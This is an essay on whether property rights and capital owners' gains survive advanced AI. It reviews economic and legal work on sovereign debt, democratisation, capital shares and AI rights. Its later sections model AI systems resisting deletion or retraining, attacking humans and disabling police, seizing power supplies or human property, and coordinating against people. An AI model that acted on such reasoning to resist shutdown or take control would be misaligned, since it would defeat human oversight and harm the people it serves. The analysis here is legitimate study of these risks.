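Reputation gives a king some reason to repay his debts, since repaying lets him borrow again. According to *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989), reputation tends to fail when a king is fighting for survival and cares little about future credit, or when he finds another source of money and no longer needs his old lenders. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews after Italian merchants began operating on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France seized the wealth of the Templars in similar circumstances. Automated production could likewise give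 a government that lives on its citizens' taxes another source of money.

The early Stuart kings of England were bad debtors. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest, refused to repay the principal and then paid nothing for several years. The lenders had to wait until 1628 for their money. The Crown also dismissed judges who ruled against it, so creditors had little to gain by suing.

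After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which James II lost the throne to William and Mary, the king needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. Because Parliament represented the wealthy, the people who stood to lose from a default could veto it. North and Weingast argue that the king kept to this arrangement because Parliament's side had already removed two kings, and because Parliament gave William enough revenue to fight France in return for its new powers.

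North and Weingast argue that newly independent courts and the rule that only the Crown could propose spending kept Parliament from acting as greedily as the kings had. The royal apparatus for enforcing arbitrary orders had also been gone since 1641, and many interests would have opposed rebuilding it.

Their main evidence is government borrowing. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, about 40% of national income. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in 1731.

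The dates are a problem for this argument. *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the 1688 revolution, partly because of wars and instability. The rates moved together with Dutch ones, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than countries that protected property less. *Political and Institutional Development in England* (Koyama, 2026) cites Gregory Clark's finding that neither the Civil War nor the revolution affected returns on farmland. Those returns should have changed if English land had been insecure before 1688.

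North and Weingast's case is therefore stronger for government debt than for property in general. Lenders provided far more money within a few years, though at high interest rates. But a landowner whom the king had never threatened gained little from a promise to repay bondholders.

Koyama thinks the main achievement was a solid coalition of elites who broadly agreed on religion, foreign policy and the powers of the Crown. In Olson's partly similar account, democracy emerges when no group can dominate all the others, as in England after its civil wars. Each group then accepts a parliament and independent judges to protect itself from the rest.

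On any of these readings, the security of property rights depends on how much the ruler needs other people. North and Weingast believed that the Crown would probably have won if it had had a standing army. AI could give a government an army with few soldiers and revenue from few taxpayers, and either would weaken a parliament's veto. The owners of the largest AI companies might keep some leverage. If most revenue came from them, the government would need them as the Crown needed the London lenders, at least until it could run the machines without them.

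### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens, because a parliament can dethrone a king only if enough people act together. Officials respect limits on their power when doing so is in their interest, which depends on how they expect citizens to react.

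Suppose two groups own 8 each. A ruler can take 3 from either or both, and he fails only if both groups resist. Resisting costs a group 1. If he tries to rob both, each group keeps 7 when both resist and 5 when neither does, while a group that resists alone keeps 4. Each will therefore resist only if it expects the other to, so two equally well-informed countries could end up with very different governments.

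A cleverer ruler robs only one group. The other group keeps 8 if it stays out and 7 if it helps the victim, so it has a reason to help only if it expects to be robbed next and to need help in return. With help, a later victim ends up with 7 instead of 5, so giving up 1 now to secure that help is worthwhile if the group values a later unit at more than half of a present one. The groups may also disagree about whether the ruler has done anything wrong, particularly if one of them benefits.

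A constitution can help by giving people a focal point, a shared rule that they settle on from several possible ones because each expects the others to. "Parliament must approve every new tax" works well because anyone can see whether Parliament has voted, but "Taxes must be fair" works badly because each group will have its own idea of fairness.

The groups can stop the ruler in the example only because he cannot govern without them. If AI means he no longer needs their labour or taxes, even united resistance may fail, and agreeing on the rules would then not help. Even before that point, people may disagree about whether a government commits a breach when it takes a tenth of an AI company's shares or puts a special levy on data centres. Better communication tools might help citizens coordinate, but a government that can monitor those tools might learn who intends to resist.

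Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, argue that legal limits depend partly on what administrators expect of one another when a government tells them to violate rights. A government can easily replace one official who refuses, but not a whole department. Well-known laws about which actions are legitimate can align administrators' expectations. If software replaces the department, fewer people are able to refuse. Designers could make the software reject unlawful seizures more reliably than officials do, but the government might choose those designers.

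### Why elites gave away votes

In the nineteenth century most Western countries extended the vote to people who then used it to redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites extended the vote to prevent unrest and revolution. Simply paying the poor would not have been enough, because a payment made during a crisis does not guarantee another once the crisis is over and the elite has no more reason to pay.

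Suppose that a revolution would give the poor 4 a year forever, but they can organize one only in a crisis year. The elite can pay them up to 10 in a crisis year and pays nothing in other years. The poor value next year's income at 90% of this year's, so a revolution is worth 40 to them. If each later year has a one-in-ten chance of being a crisis, the elite's best offer is worth 19, made up of 10 now and 9 in expected later payments. This is less than 40, so the poor revolt. Votes that bring the poor 5 every year are worth 50 to them, which is enough to prevent a revolution. The elite therefore prefers to give them votes if it would lose more in a revolution than by doing so.

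If half of all later years were years of crisis, the same policy of paying only under threat would be worth 55 to the poor, and they would accept it without the right to vote. People whose power comes and goes therefore need formal rights more than people who can renew their threat at any time.

AI would make it less likely that ordinary people could make such a threat again, for example by refusing to work. If ordinary people expected this crisis to be the last, the elite's best offer in the example would be worth only 10. A promise of a generous income for everyone after AGI has the same weakness if the people making it will not need anything from the recipients by then. The recipients would do better to ask for votes or shares while they still have something to withhold. However, the figure of 50 assumes that the votes keep producing 5 a year after the danger has passed, and elites do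 not always allow that.

### How an elite can lose office and keep its rules

Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, model a small elite and a large body of citizens who compete for power in every period. Each side can spend money to gain de facto power, for example through bribery, paramilitaries or control of parties. Citizens also have some power from their numbers. The amount varies unpredictably with how well they organize, and democracy adds a fixed amount. The side with more power chooses the economic institutions for that period and the political regime for the next.

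The economic choice is between a competitive labour market and one that holds wages down. Suppose there are 1,000 workers, who each produce 1, and 10 landowners. In a competitive market, each worker earns 1 and the landowners make no profit. If repression wastes a tenth of output and gives workers 60% of the rest, each worker earns 0.54 and each landowner gets 36. The workers lose 460 altogether and the landowners gain only 360, but each landowner has 36 at stake and each worker only 0.46, so in equilibrium only the landowning elite spends money on power.

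Now suppose democracy gives the citizens a bonus worth 20 units of power, and each unit of spending buys the elite one unit of power. Each landowner spends until the last unit raises the chance of victory by just enough to cover its cost. Neither that cost nor the prize for winning depends on the present regime, so the landowners stop at the same chance of winning under either regime. To reach it in a democracy, they spend 20 more units in total, or 2 each. The vote changes who holds office but not how often the country has repressive labour rules.

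Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance and see a similar pattern in the American South. Slavery ended and former slaves gained the vote, but planters kept an economy of large plantations and cheap labour through disenfranchisement, violence and rules that stopped workers from moving. In a second version of the model, regimes are harder to change than economic rules. Democracy can then survive for a long time, but the elite gets its preferred rules even more often than under a dictatorship because the elite also spends money in the hope of ending democracy.

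The offset is exact only if the elite's money buys as much power in a democracy as in a dictatorship, and the cost of power does not rise faster as the elite buys more. A moderate increase in the democratic bonus makes the elite fight harder and win more often, but a large enough increase can make fighting pointless, making democracy permanent. Reform is also more likely to succeed if it reduces what the elite can gain from power, or its ability to buy power, while extending the vote.

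AI would change several of these quantities. The elite would gain less from holding down wages because it would hire fewer workers. Owners of machines would instead have a growing interest in keeping taxes on those machines low, and the fewer the owners, the more each would have at stake. AI that writes propaganda or guards buildings would let them buy more power with each dollar, while citizens who could no longer strike would have less power. These changes make the elite more likely to get the rules it wants, unless democratic institutions are strong enough to make the attempt hopeless.

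That favors the property of whoever is in the elite. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite's membership never changes, even if the regime does. A family with a house and a pension fund was probably never in the elite, and today's large landowners may not be in it once power depends on controlling AI.

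## The view that property rights will hold and capital owners will gain

Forecasters who expect today's owners to do well after AGI mostly ask who will receive the income if ownership stays secure, and leave out the struggle for power. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), economist Philip Trammell and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel say they think that without heavy redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the time of the transition to AGI, or to their heirs.

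### Why capital and labour have needed each other

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, unless a large war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital and labour have been complements, meaning that each is more useful when there is more of the other. For example, a worker who already has two hammers gains little from a third. As owners accumulate hammers, the return on each hammer falls and wages rise, which partly offsets the growth in inequality.

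The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can substitute between capital and labour. In the standard formula, capital income divided by labour income is proportional to (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ), where K/L is capital per worker. Suppose capital starts with a third of national income and technology does not change.

| Elasticity (σ) | Capital's share at the start | With 100 times the capital per worker | With 10,000 times |
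|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 83% | 98% |

When σ is below 1, capital owners' combined share of income falls as they accumulate more capital. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They add that inventors mostly try to save labour, which would make little sense if labour were not the scarce input. Capital's share in rich countries has historically stayed between 20% and 40%. The share did not collapse, as it does in the first row, because new technology kept giving workers more machines to use.

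### What full automation changes

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines can make every good or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, perhaps for high wages, but production would no longer require them. Additional robots would then be useful even without additional workers, and the share of income going to the robots' owners would approach 100%.

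Ownership is already much more concentrated than income. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, about 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares and the poorest half own 1%. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, which contribute nothing to building robots or running data centres. Families whose main asset is a house could therefore fall far behind even if they keep it.

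If everybody then saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax and suffered no shocks, inequality would settle at a high level. Trammell and Patel suggest an income Gini of 0.95, compared with a recorded maximum of 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But people save at different rates. If two families start with equal wealth and both earn 20% a year, one that reinvests nine-tenths of its income grows its wealth by 18% a year, while one that reinvests half grows its wealth by 10%. After fifty years the first family is about 33 times as rich as the second. In the past, the first family's saving would have helped the second by pushing down returns and raising wages, but with full automation it does neither.

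Large investors may also earn higher returns than small ones, because young companies often grow fastest while they are private and closed to small investors. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel attribute much of this rise to companies whose value lies in secret technology, which small investors cannot judge. They accept that AI might reverse the trend by making such companies easier to value. They also expect that people who start with little will no longer make fortunes by founding companies once the entrepreneurs are machines that somebody owns.

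Trammell has since put more weight on what people will want to buy. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, he said that full automation could even raise labour's share if people quickly got all they wanted of what machines make and spent the rest on human performers and carers. He thinks it more likely that machines will keep producing new things to buy. He added that people who always want more of what capital can provide will save the most, so in the long run they would own most of the wealth and spend it on machines.

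### Albrecht's reply

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) finds a rising capital share plausible but thinks Trammell and Patel conclude too quickly that it will reach 100%. He describes two ways labour's share could fall almost to zero. Either machines and people are perfect substitutes, or capital grows without limit while workers still earn something. If capital stops growing at some point, its share might settle at 70% or 80%.

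The first route is less separate than Albrecht suggests. If a robot does exactly what a worker does, the worker can still earn what the robot costs, and labour's share vanishes only as robots become very numerous or very cheap. The second condition is therefore the important one. Savers add to capital only while its return covers depreciation and their impatience. He puts impatience at about 3% a year and depreciation on advanced AI hardware at perhaps 30%, mostly because new models make old ones obsolete. An extra machine must then earn more than 33% of its price every year, however many machines already exist.

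That is less demanding than it sounds, because a machine only has to pay for itself in about three years. Albrecht's comparison also leaves out a benefit of obsolescence. An old chip loses value partly because the same money now buys a better one, so each dollar saved adds more computing power than before. Obsolescence has also sometimes been slower than he supposes. According to Patel, renting an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, cost more in mid-2026 than it had three years earlier, because better AI models had made computing more valuable. Albrecht is still right that the endpoint requires much more than the trend, because a few years of booming demand cannot establish that returns will stay above 33% forever, and shortages of land or energy could still bring them down.

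Albrecht also objects to the remedy Trammell and Patel want, a high, progressive and worldwide tax on capital. He argues that savers who insist on a certain return after tax will save less until they get it, and that wages will fall because each worker will have less equipment.

Suppose output is the square root of capital times labour, there is one unit of labour, and savers require a 5% return after tax. With no tax, they build up 100 units of capital, output is 10, and workers get 5. A 50% tax on capital income means capital must earn 10% before tax. Savers then let the stock shrink to 25, output falls to 5, and wages fall to 2.5. The tax raises 1.25. Even if workers receive all of it, they end up with 3.75, less than the 5 they got before the tax.

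This is a strong argument against such a tax while most people live on wages, but it weakens as wages disappear. If machines produce everything and people without capital earn nothing, the tax cannot lower their wages. It slows growth, but they would be much better off with half of capital's income than with none. Albrecht believes the tax would fail even then, because people would not save. But machines in that economy earn more than savers require, so savers could still be willing to invest under a moderate tax.

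The tax is also in tension with an argument that relies on secure ownership. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, calls aggressive wealth taxation the "nice" case of failing to respect private property. Trammell and Patel want governments to take a good deal of property, so they don't need it to be untouchable, but they do need a human government strong enough to collect the tax and willing to share the proceeds.

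### Why owners might keep what they own

Trammell and Patel describe what would follow if capital drives growth and Piketty's account of inequality applies. They do not try to prove that courts and governments would keep protecting owners. Patel's summary when he shared the essay was less cautious. He wrote that full automation would "probably lead to ever-increasing inequality" and that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would control "all the galaxies" (Trammell and Patel). That forecast depends on property rights holding for a very long time.

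Competition between countries is one good reason to expect that property rights might hold and capital owners might gain. Investors cannot easily move a factory, but they can build the next one elsewhere. Trammell and Patel calculate that if one of two countries raises its tax, the other will have twice as much capital after around a decade if returns are 5% a year, and after a year or less if returns are 100%. The country that attracts the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined. Governments that protected investors would then become richer and stronger than those that took their wealth.

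Property rights may also persist because people in office tend to defend the rules they benefit from, and a rapid change would give their opponents little time to organize a different system. If engineers train AI systems to obey the law and the companies that run them, the systems would start out under existing law, and nobody would have to decide again who owns what.

Some writers go further and expect wealth to matter more than it does now. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a response to an essay on the blog No Set Gauge, summarizes the argument. AI would take over all work, including founding companies, so nobody could move up by working. Everyone would have about equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return, so existing fortunes would grow at the same rate and keep their order. This prediction is milder than Trammell and Patel's, since relative gaps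 in wealth would stay the same rather than widen.

Money would also buy more than it does now because it could buy talent directly. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin. SpaceX started two years later with much less money and still overtook it, largely because of the people it attracted. Anyone who pays for the chips could copy an AI as good as the best engineers, so a rich latecomer would no longer depend on recruiting people like that.

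These reasons apply to some owners more than others. Competition for investment protects owners only while governments need private investors and could lose them to other countries. If one country outgrows all the others, its investors have nowhere better to go. Continuity helps a large shareholder with friends in office more than a pensioner with a few index funds, whose losses would do the government little harm.

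### What the assumption is worth

Zvi lists several premises that Trammell and Patel leave unstated: humans remain the main holders of capital, they invest sensibly in a world of superior minds, and others respect private property indefinitely and at any scale. He grants that their conclusion follows if all of this is true, but he disputes the premises. He quotes Ben Thompson, who finds it odd that AI would become so capable and still remain subject to human control and 2025's property law.

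Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher whose objections Zvi endorses, expects the human share of capital to fall towards zero. He is one of several critics who think that economists take secure ownership for granted. They object that a model that treats property as given already assumes an answer to who will govern and who will command the police. The economists partly accept this. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told Patel that his and Trammell's models include no political economy.

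Critics have also illustrated this complaint with numbers. Suppose a forecast rests on ten independent assumptions, each 60% likely to be true, and an error in any one could overturn the result. The chance that all ten hold is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. On this view, a forecast that seems reasonable at every step may be almost worthless as a whole.

The multiplication is valid only if the assumptions are independent, and many of them have a common cause. Without independence, ten assumptions that are each 60% likely could have any chance from zero to 60% of all holding. Suppose there is an even chance that people keep control of AI, and that each assumption has a 95% chance of holding if they do and a 25% chance if they don't. Each is still 60% likely overall, but the chance that all ten hold is now about 30%, fifty times as high. If Thompson is right, however, AI that can do everything makes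 human control less likely, so two of the assumptions are negatively correlated and the true chance could be lower than 0.6%.

Not every result depends on every assumption. If AIs came to own capital, or to influence what people want, machines could still replace workers, output could still grow rapidly and labour's share could still fall. These predictions are about how much income goes to the owners of assets, whoever they are. Trammell and Patel's prediction that today's investors and their heirs will be those owners depends on property rights, so it would be wrong if ownership fails, but the rest of the essay would be much less affected.

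### Small risks over a long time

Even a small yearly risk of losing everything makes a large difference to a prediction about an owner's heirs. If that risk is h every year, the chance of still owning the asset after n years is (1 − h)^n.

| Yearly chance of total loss | Still owned after 30 years | Still owned after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% |
| 1% | 74% | 37% |
| 5% | 21% | 0.6% |

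A 1% annual risk of losing property would hardly worry someone who plans to retire in ten years, but it gives a family only slightly better than a one-in-three chance of still owning its property after a century. Owning a galaxy would presumably require property rights to last at least a thousand years, and for an even chance of that, the risk would have to stay below 0.07% a year.

High returns can hide the risk of total loss from anyone who looks only at total wealth. If an asset earns 20% a year and carries a 5% yearly risk of total loss, owners' average wealth still grows about fifty-fold in thirty years. But by then only about a fifth of owners still have the asset, now worth 237 times its original value, and the rest have nothing.

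Owners can spread the risk if the losses are independent. Someone who divides a fortune equally among ten countries, each with a separate 5% yearly risk of total loss, has a 91% chance of keeping at least one of the ten parts after thirty years. Dividing the fortune doesn't help if a single event, such as a loss of control over AI, would wipe out all ten.

The risk is also unlikely to be the same every year. It may be high while AI is changing who holds power and low once a new order has settled. An owner who faces a single 50% risk during the change and 0.1% a year afterwards has a 45% chance of still owning the asset after a century, compared with 37% under a steady risk of 1% a year. Most of that owner's risk falls within the few years of change, which most of the models that assume secure property leave out.

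### Saving when the savings may be lost

Whether people who expect to lose property will save less depends on how much they expect to lose. Take a saver who has 100 to divide between the present and the future, earns no interest, and values the two equally. If the savings are safe, the saver puts aside 50. Suppose instead there is an even chance that the government will take half of the savings. Economists often assume log utility, meaning that every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. Under this assumption, the saver still puts aside 50, because the smaller reward for saving and the greater need for it cancel out. A more cautious saver, with a relative risk aversion of 2, puts aside 55.

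A saver with log utility puts aside only 33 if the government might instead take everything and leave the saver to live on benefits. Extra saving is useless if everything is seized, so the saver has less reason to give up consumption now. An expected levy may therefore leave saving unchanged or even raise it, while fear of complete confiscation lowers it.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) has a related result, although it deals with damage from AI rather than expropriation. In its model, AI agents may divert capacity from useful work, which makes a loss to the whole economy more likely. In one simulation, a loss reduces AI capacity by 20%. The agents then have more reason to use the remaining capacity productively, and the chance of another loss falls from 4.88% to 2.97%. Households with log utility save a constant share of their income, so they save less after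 a loss, but the chance of another loss rises again as their saving rebuilds AI capacity. A fixed yearly rate cannot capture this risk, because it grows with the wealth exposed to it.

People may also save more because they expect wealth held when AI arrives to give them a larger share of the labour it provides. Maresca (2025) models this in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In the model, AI replaces all human labour when it arrives, and each household receives a share of AI labour that depends on how much capital it owns at that moment. The parameter λ sets how strongly the share depends on capital. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share. A household with 10% more capital than average gets 10% more AI labour than average if λ is 1, 21% more if λ is 2 and 46% more if λ is 4.

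With λ at 1, the one-year interest rate before AI arrives rises to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the race. A household that lends its money holds less capital when AI arrives and so gets less AI labour, and borrowers must compensate it for that. All households save more to get ahead, but because they all do it, they consume less in the meantime and end up in the same relative positions. Maresca took the AI arrival dates from forecasters who follow the field closely, and accepts that most households probably expect much less change.

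Every household in this model keeps its savings. If there were a substantial chance that a government would cancel households' claims or distribute AI labour equally, extra capital would be worth less and the race would slow. Maresca allows that the rich might get their larger share through politics as well as markets, but leaves out how. The parameter λ therefore stands in for much of the politics. A high value describes a society in which wealth brings control of AI, and a value of 0 has the same effect as a government giving each person an equal stake.

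Interest rates alone could not show which outcome people expect. Lenders who want a 4% return and expect a 5% chance each year of losing everything must charge about 9.5%, close to the bottom of Maresca's range. A rate of 10% could therefore mean that people are trying to own as much as possible before AGI, or that they are afraid of losing what they lend.

Saving may fail to protect people even if their property rights hold. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) finds that households cannot fully insure themselves against AI by owning part of it, because much of the capital that will displace them does not exist yet. Someone who buys every listed share today still owns nothing of a company that starts in five years. If that company and others like it take most of the profits, the investor's shares may lose most of their value.

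## The view that AI agents would have reasons to respect property

If AI agents come to run most companies, banks and registers, human owners will depend on those AIs to honour their property claims. Some writers argue that AIs would have selfish reasons to do so. One argument is that an AI would gain more by trading with people than by robbing them. Another is that AIs would need property rules among themselves, and that robbing people would weaken those rules. The two arguments fail under different conditions, but both lead to the proposal that people should let AIs own property, which no present law allows.

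### A conflict that leaves both sides worse off

The law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the fact that an AI system is now its owner's property. The owner may retrain or delete the system, and has good reason to if their goals differ. A system whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. But an AI cannot achieve its goals after deletion, so it has reason to resist. Because police and governments would side with the owner, the AI also has reason to disable them.

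The model has two players, humans and AIs, and each can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack is anything that stops the AIs from pursuing their goals, including shutdown and retraining. An AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing theirs.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

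This is a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking brings each side 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order depends on the assumption that striking first is much better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation, but they chose this one because they find it plausible and because it is the hardest to escape.

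Threats of punishment do not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose by breaking the law. A right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose it raises the payoff of an AI that obeys while humans exploit it from 0 to 1,500, and lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI now prefers obeying to fighting, and humans still prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. But humans must give up more than 1,000 to make the AI obey, and must keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it. If their payoff before granting the right were 3,999 instead of 5,000, they could not do both. The promise is also hard to believe, since everything the AI gains from it is a loss to humans, who could take the right away later.

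### Trade as a reason not to fight

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make enforceable contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Contracts are of little use to an AI that cannot keep what it earns or sue someone who wrecks its hardware, so the proposal also includes the rights to own property and to claim compensation for harm. A court can enforce the sale of a vaccine, but an agreement not to go to war would be useless, because if one side destroyed the other, no court would be left to hear the case.

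In their example, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. Attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000 but ends trade for good. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, so trading is better than attacking. They leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than present ones, and say that including it would generally only raise the number of trades needed.

This is true only of very patient players. If each trade counts for a fraction δ of the one before it, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. How demanding this is depends on how often the two sides trade. If they trade once a day, a player can value next year's gains at about 80% of this year's and still be patient enough, but if they trade once a year, almost nobody would be.

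Suppose trade with humans is worth 1 per period to an AI, and seizing their property is worth 20 once. If the AI values each period at a fraction δ of the one before, trading forever is worth 1/(1 − δ), so it has reason to respect property only if δ is at least 0.95. Both impatience and uncertainty about the future lower δ. An AI that values the next period at 98% of this one, but sees a 4% chance that somebody will delete it first, has a δ of about 0.94 and would do better to seize the property. Secure rights for AIs would reduce the chance of deletion and so make human property safer.

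The required patience rises as human labour loses value.

| Value of trade to the AI each period | How much the next period must count |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% |
| 0 | No amount of patience is enough |

Peace could break down well before trade becomes worthless. If an AI values the next period at 97% of this one, it loses 0.6 for each period it delays a seizure worth 20, so it will trade as long as trade brings in more than that per period. If the value of trade starts at 1 and falls by 5% a period, the AI will seize after about ten periods. Humans who foresee this have a reason to attack first, while they still can, and an AI that foresees their attack has a reason to act sooner. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their result requires a game with no fixed last round.

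### How long people would have something to sell

Salib and Goldstein think human labour could stay valuable to AIs for longer than most people expect, because of comparative advantage. Their example is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer still hires the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI that is better than people at everything might likewise hire them to free its resources for what it values most.

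Whether an AI would gain by employing people instead of machines depends on which resource is scarce. Suppose a robot needs 2 units of energy and 1 unit of chip time to maintain a server, while a human worker needs 10 units of energy and no chip time. If chip time costs 100 per unit and energy costs 1, the robot costs 102 and the human only 10. If energy costs 100 and chip time costs 1, the robot costs 201 and the human 1,000. In the second case, Salib and Goldstein write, the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope that a very capable AI would end an energy shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors. But it might also end the chip shortage, and then it could afford to build a machine for every job it now gives to people.

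Comparative advantage also protects workers better than owners. A retired shareholder has no labour to sell, and an AI could seize her shares and still pay technicians to work. Salib and Goldstein's model leaves out this possibility because it treats humanity as a single player that trades, suffers and retaliates as one. Owners can sell land or machines to AIs, but only once, and Salib and Goldstein accept that peace then depends on trade in human labour.

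### Which AIs the argument covers

Salib and Goldstein's argument applies to AIs in a wide middle range of power, which might win a war against humanity but would risk a great deal by starting one. People can reliably control a less powerful AI, so giving it rights makes little difference to safety. A more powerful AI could defeat humanity with almost no losses and would gain nothing from trading with it, so rights would not restrain it.

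Even there, rights make peace possible but not certain, because attacking is still the best response to an opponent who is about to attack. On Salib and Goldstein's figures for war, if trade is worth 6,000 to each side in total, each should keep the peace only if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is below 50%. If trade is worth 15,000, each side can tolerate a chance of up to 91%. At 5,001, where trade is worth barely more than seizure, a 0.1% chance is enough to make attacking the better choice. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant rights early, before AIs are able to fight. At that stage people could still take everything an AI produces, so letting it keep part would be a credible sign that they intend to cooperate.

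Property could also help an AI become strong enough not to need people. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, including bans on buying weapons and on improving itself without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI gain power, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. They would deny AIs rights to privacy and unrestricted copying. These rules might work for a time, but a wealthy AI can buy influence over the officials who enforce them.

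Salib and Goldstein cite research linking trade to peace, including a randomized trial by Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo. Israelis who had the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these people had acquired a financial stake, not a need for anyone's labour, so the result is at least as relevant to a different argument, that AIs would protect property because they own some.

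### Property as a rule among AIs

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* makes an argument that still applies if AIs have no use for human labour. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He asks why the other 49 American states do not take Alaska's property, which he values at about $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because everyone else would fear being next and stop working and investing. He cites the economic collapse under the Bolsheviks as an example.

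On this view, secure property is a focal point that does not depend on affection between the parties or a balance of force. AIs with savings, suppliers and customers would depend on the same property rules as humans. If some AIs robbed humans, every AI would have to wonder whether those rules still protected it. As long as the rules held, people could live on rent and dividends without doing anything useful for AIs.

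Assadi's argument implies a simple formula, though Assadi doesn't state one. Let G be what an AI gains from seizing human property, L what it loses if property rights in general break down, and p the chance that the seizure causes that breakdown. The AI respects human property if p × L is greater than G. If G is 5 and L is 50, the break-even value of p is 10%.

| | Gain from seizure (G) | Possible loss (L) | Break-even chance (p) |
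|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 50 | 10% |
| AI has nothing to lose | 5 | 0 | None is enough |
| AI has ten times as much to lose | 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Humans own ten times as much | 50 | 50 | 100% |

The second row supports letting AIs own property, since an AI with nothing to lose has no reason to protect the system. The third row suggests that people may become safer as AIs grow richer, because human property would then be worth little compared with what AIs would risk by seizing it. However, p may fall at the same time, since robbing a small and powerless group might not alarm anyone else.

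The argument therefore depends on what AIs would infer if humans were robbed. Assadi considers three other rules they might settle on: property rights only for a single dominant AI, only for the AIs best at coordinating, or only for AIs.

### A single dominant AI

Assadi accepts that an AI able to do everything by itself would not need other agents to work or invest, so the formula would not restrain it. Whether such an AI will emerge depends partly on how fast AI can improve its own software. In the model he uses, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. He puts the chance that r has recently been above 1 at about 50%. But chips and data also grew during that period, whereas in a sudden software explosion the chip supply would be fixed and AIs would have to produce all their own data. He therefore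 gives such an explosion only a 5–10% chance.

Assadi expects AIs to join the economy gradually because their skills are so uneven. Early in 2026 he noted that models could solve olympiad problems but struggled to book a flight or replace a junior programmer. Some of these examples are already out of date, because agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. His argument requires only that AIs spend some years using human banks, courts and contracts before they could do without them, but fast progress shortens that period.

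### AIs that coordinate better than people

AIs might work together so well that they could rob humans without starting to fear one another. Assadi doubts this, because even fully rational parties fail to agree when they have private information or cannot bind themselves to a deal. Showing one another their code would not solve this, since neural networks are hard to interpret. Several AIs could jointly design another AI to enforce a treaty, but one of them might hide a back door in it. He adds that Amazon is far better organized than a man selling ice cream on a beach but does not take his cart. However, a government stronger than Amazon protects the ice cream seller, which weakens the comparison.

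In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, host Daniel Filan objected that humans do not extend property rights to animals. Assadi replied, borrowing an example from researcher Katja Grace, that people would happily pay ants to clean pipes if ants could understand the offer. AIs and humans, by contrast, can already talk to each other. Filan answered that AIs might develop something as far beyond people as trade is beyond ants, such as running accurate simulations of one another before making a deal. Assadi thought people might be able to take part in that too. He also thought some AIs would lack any such new ability themselves and would side with humans out of fear.

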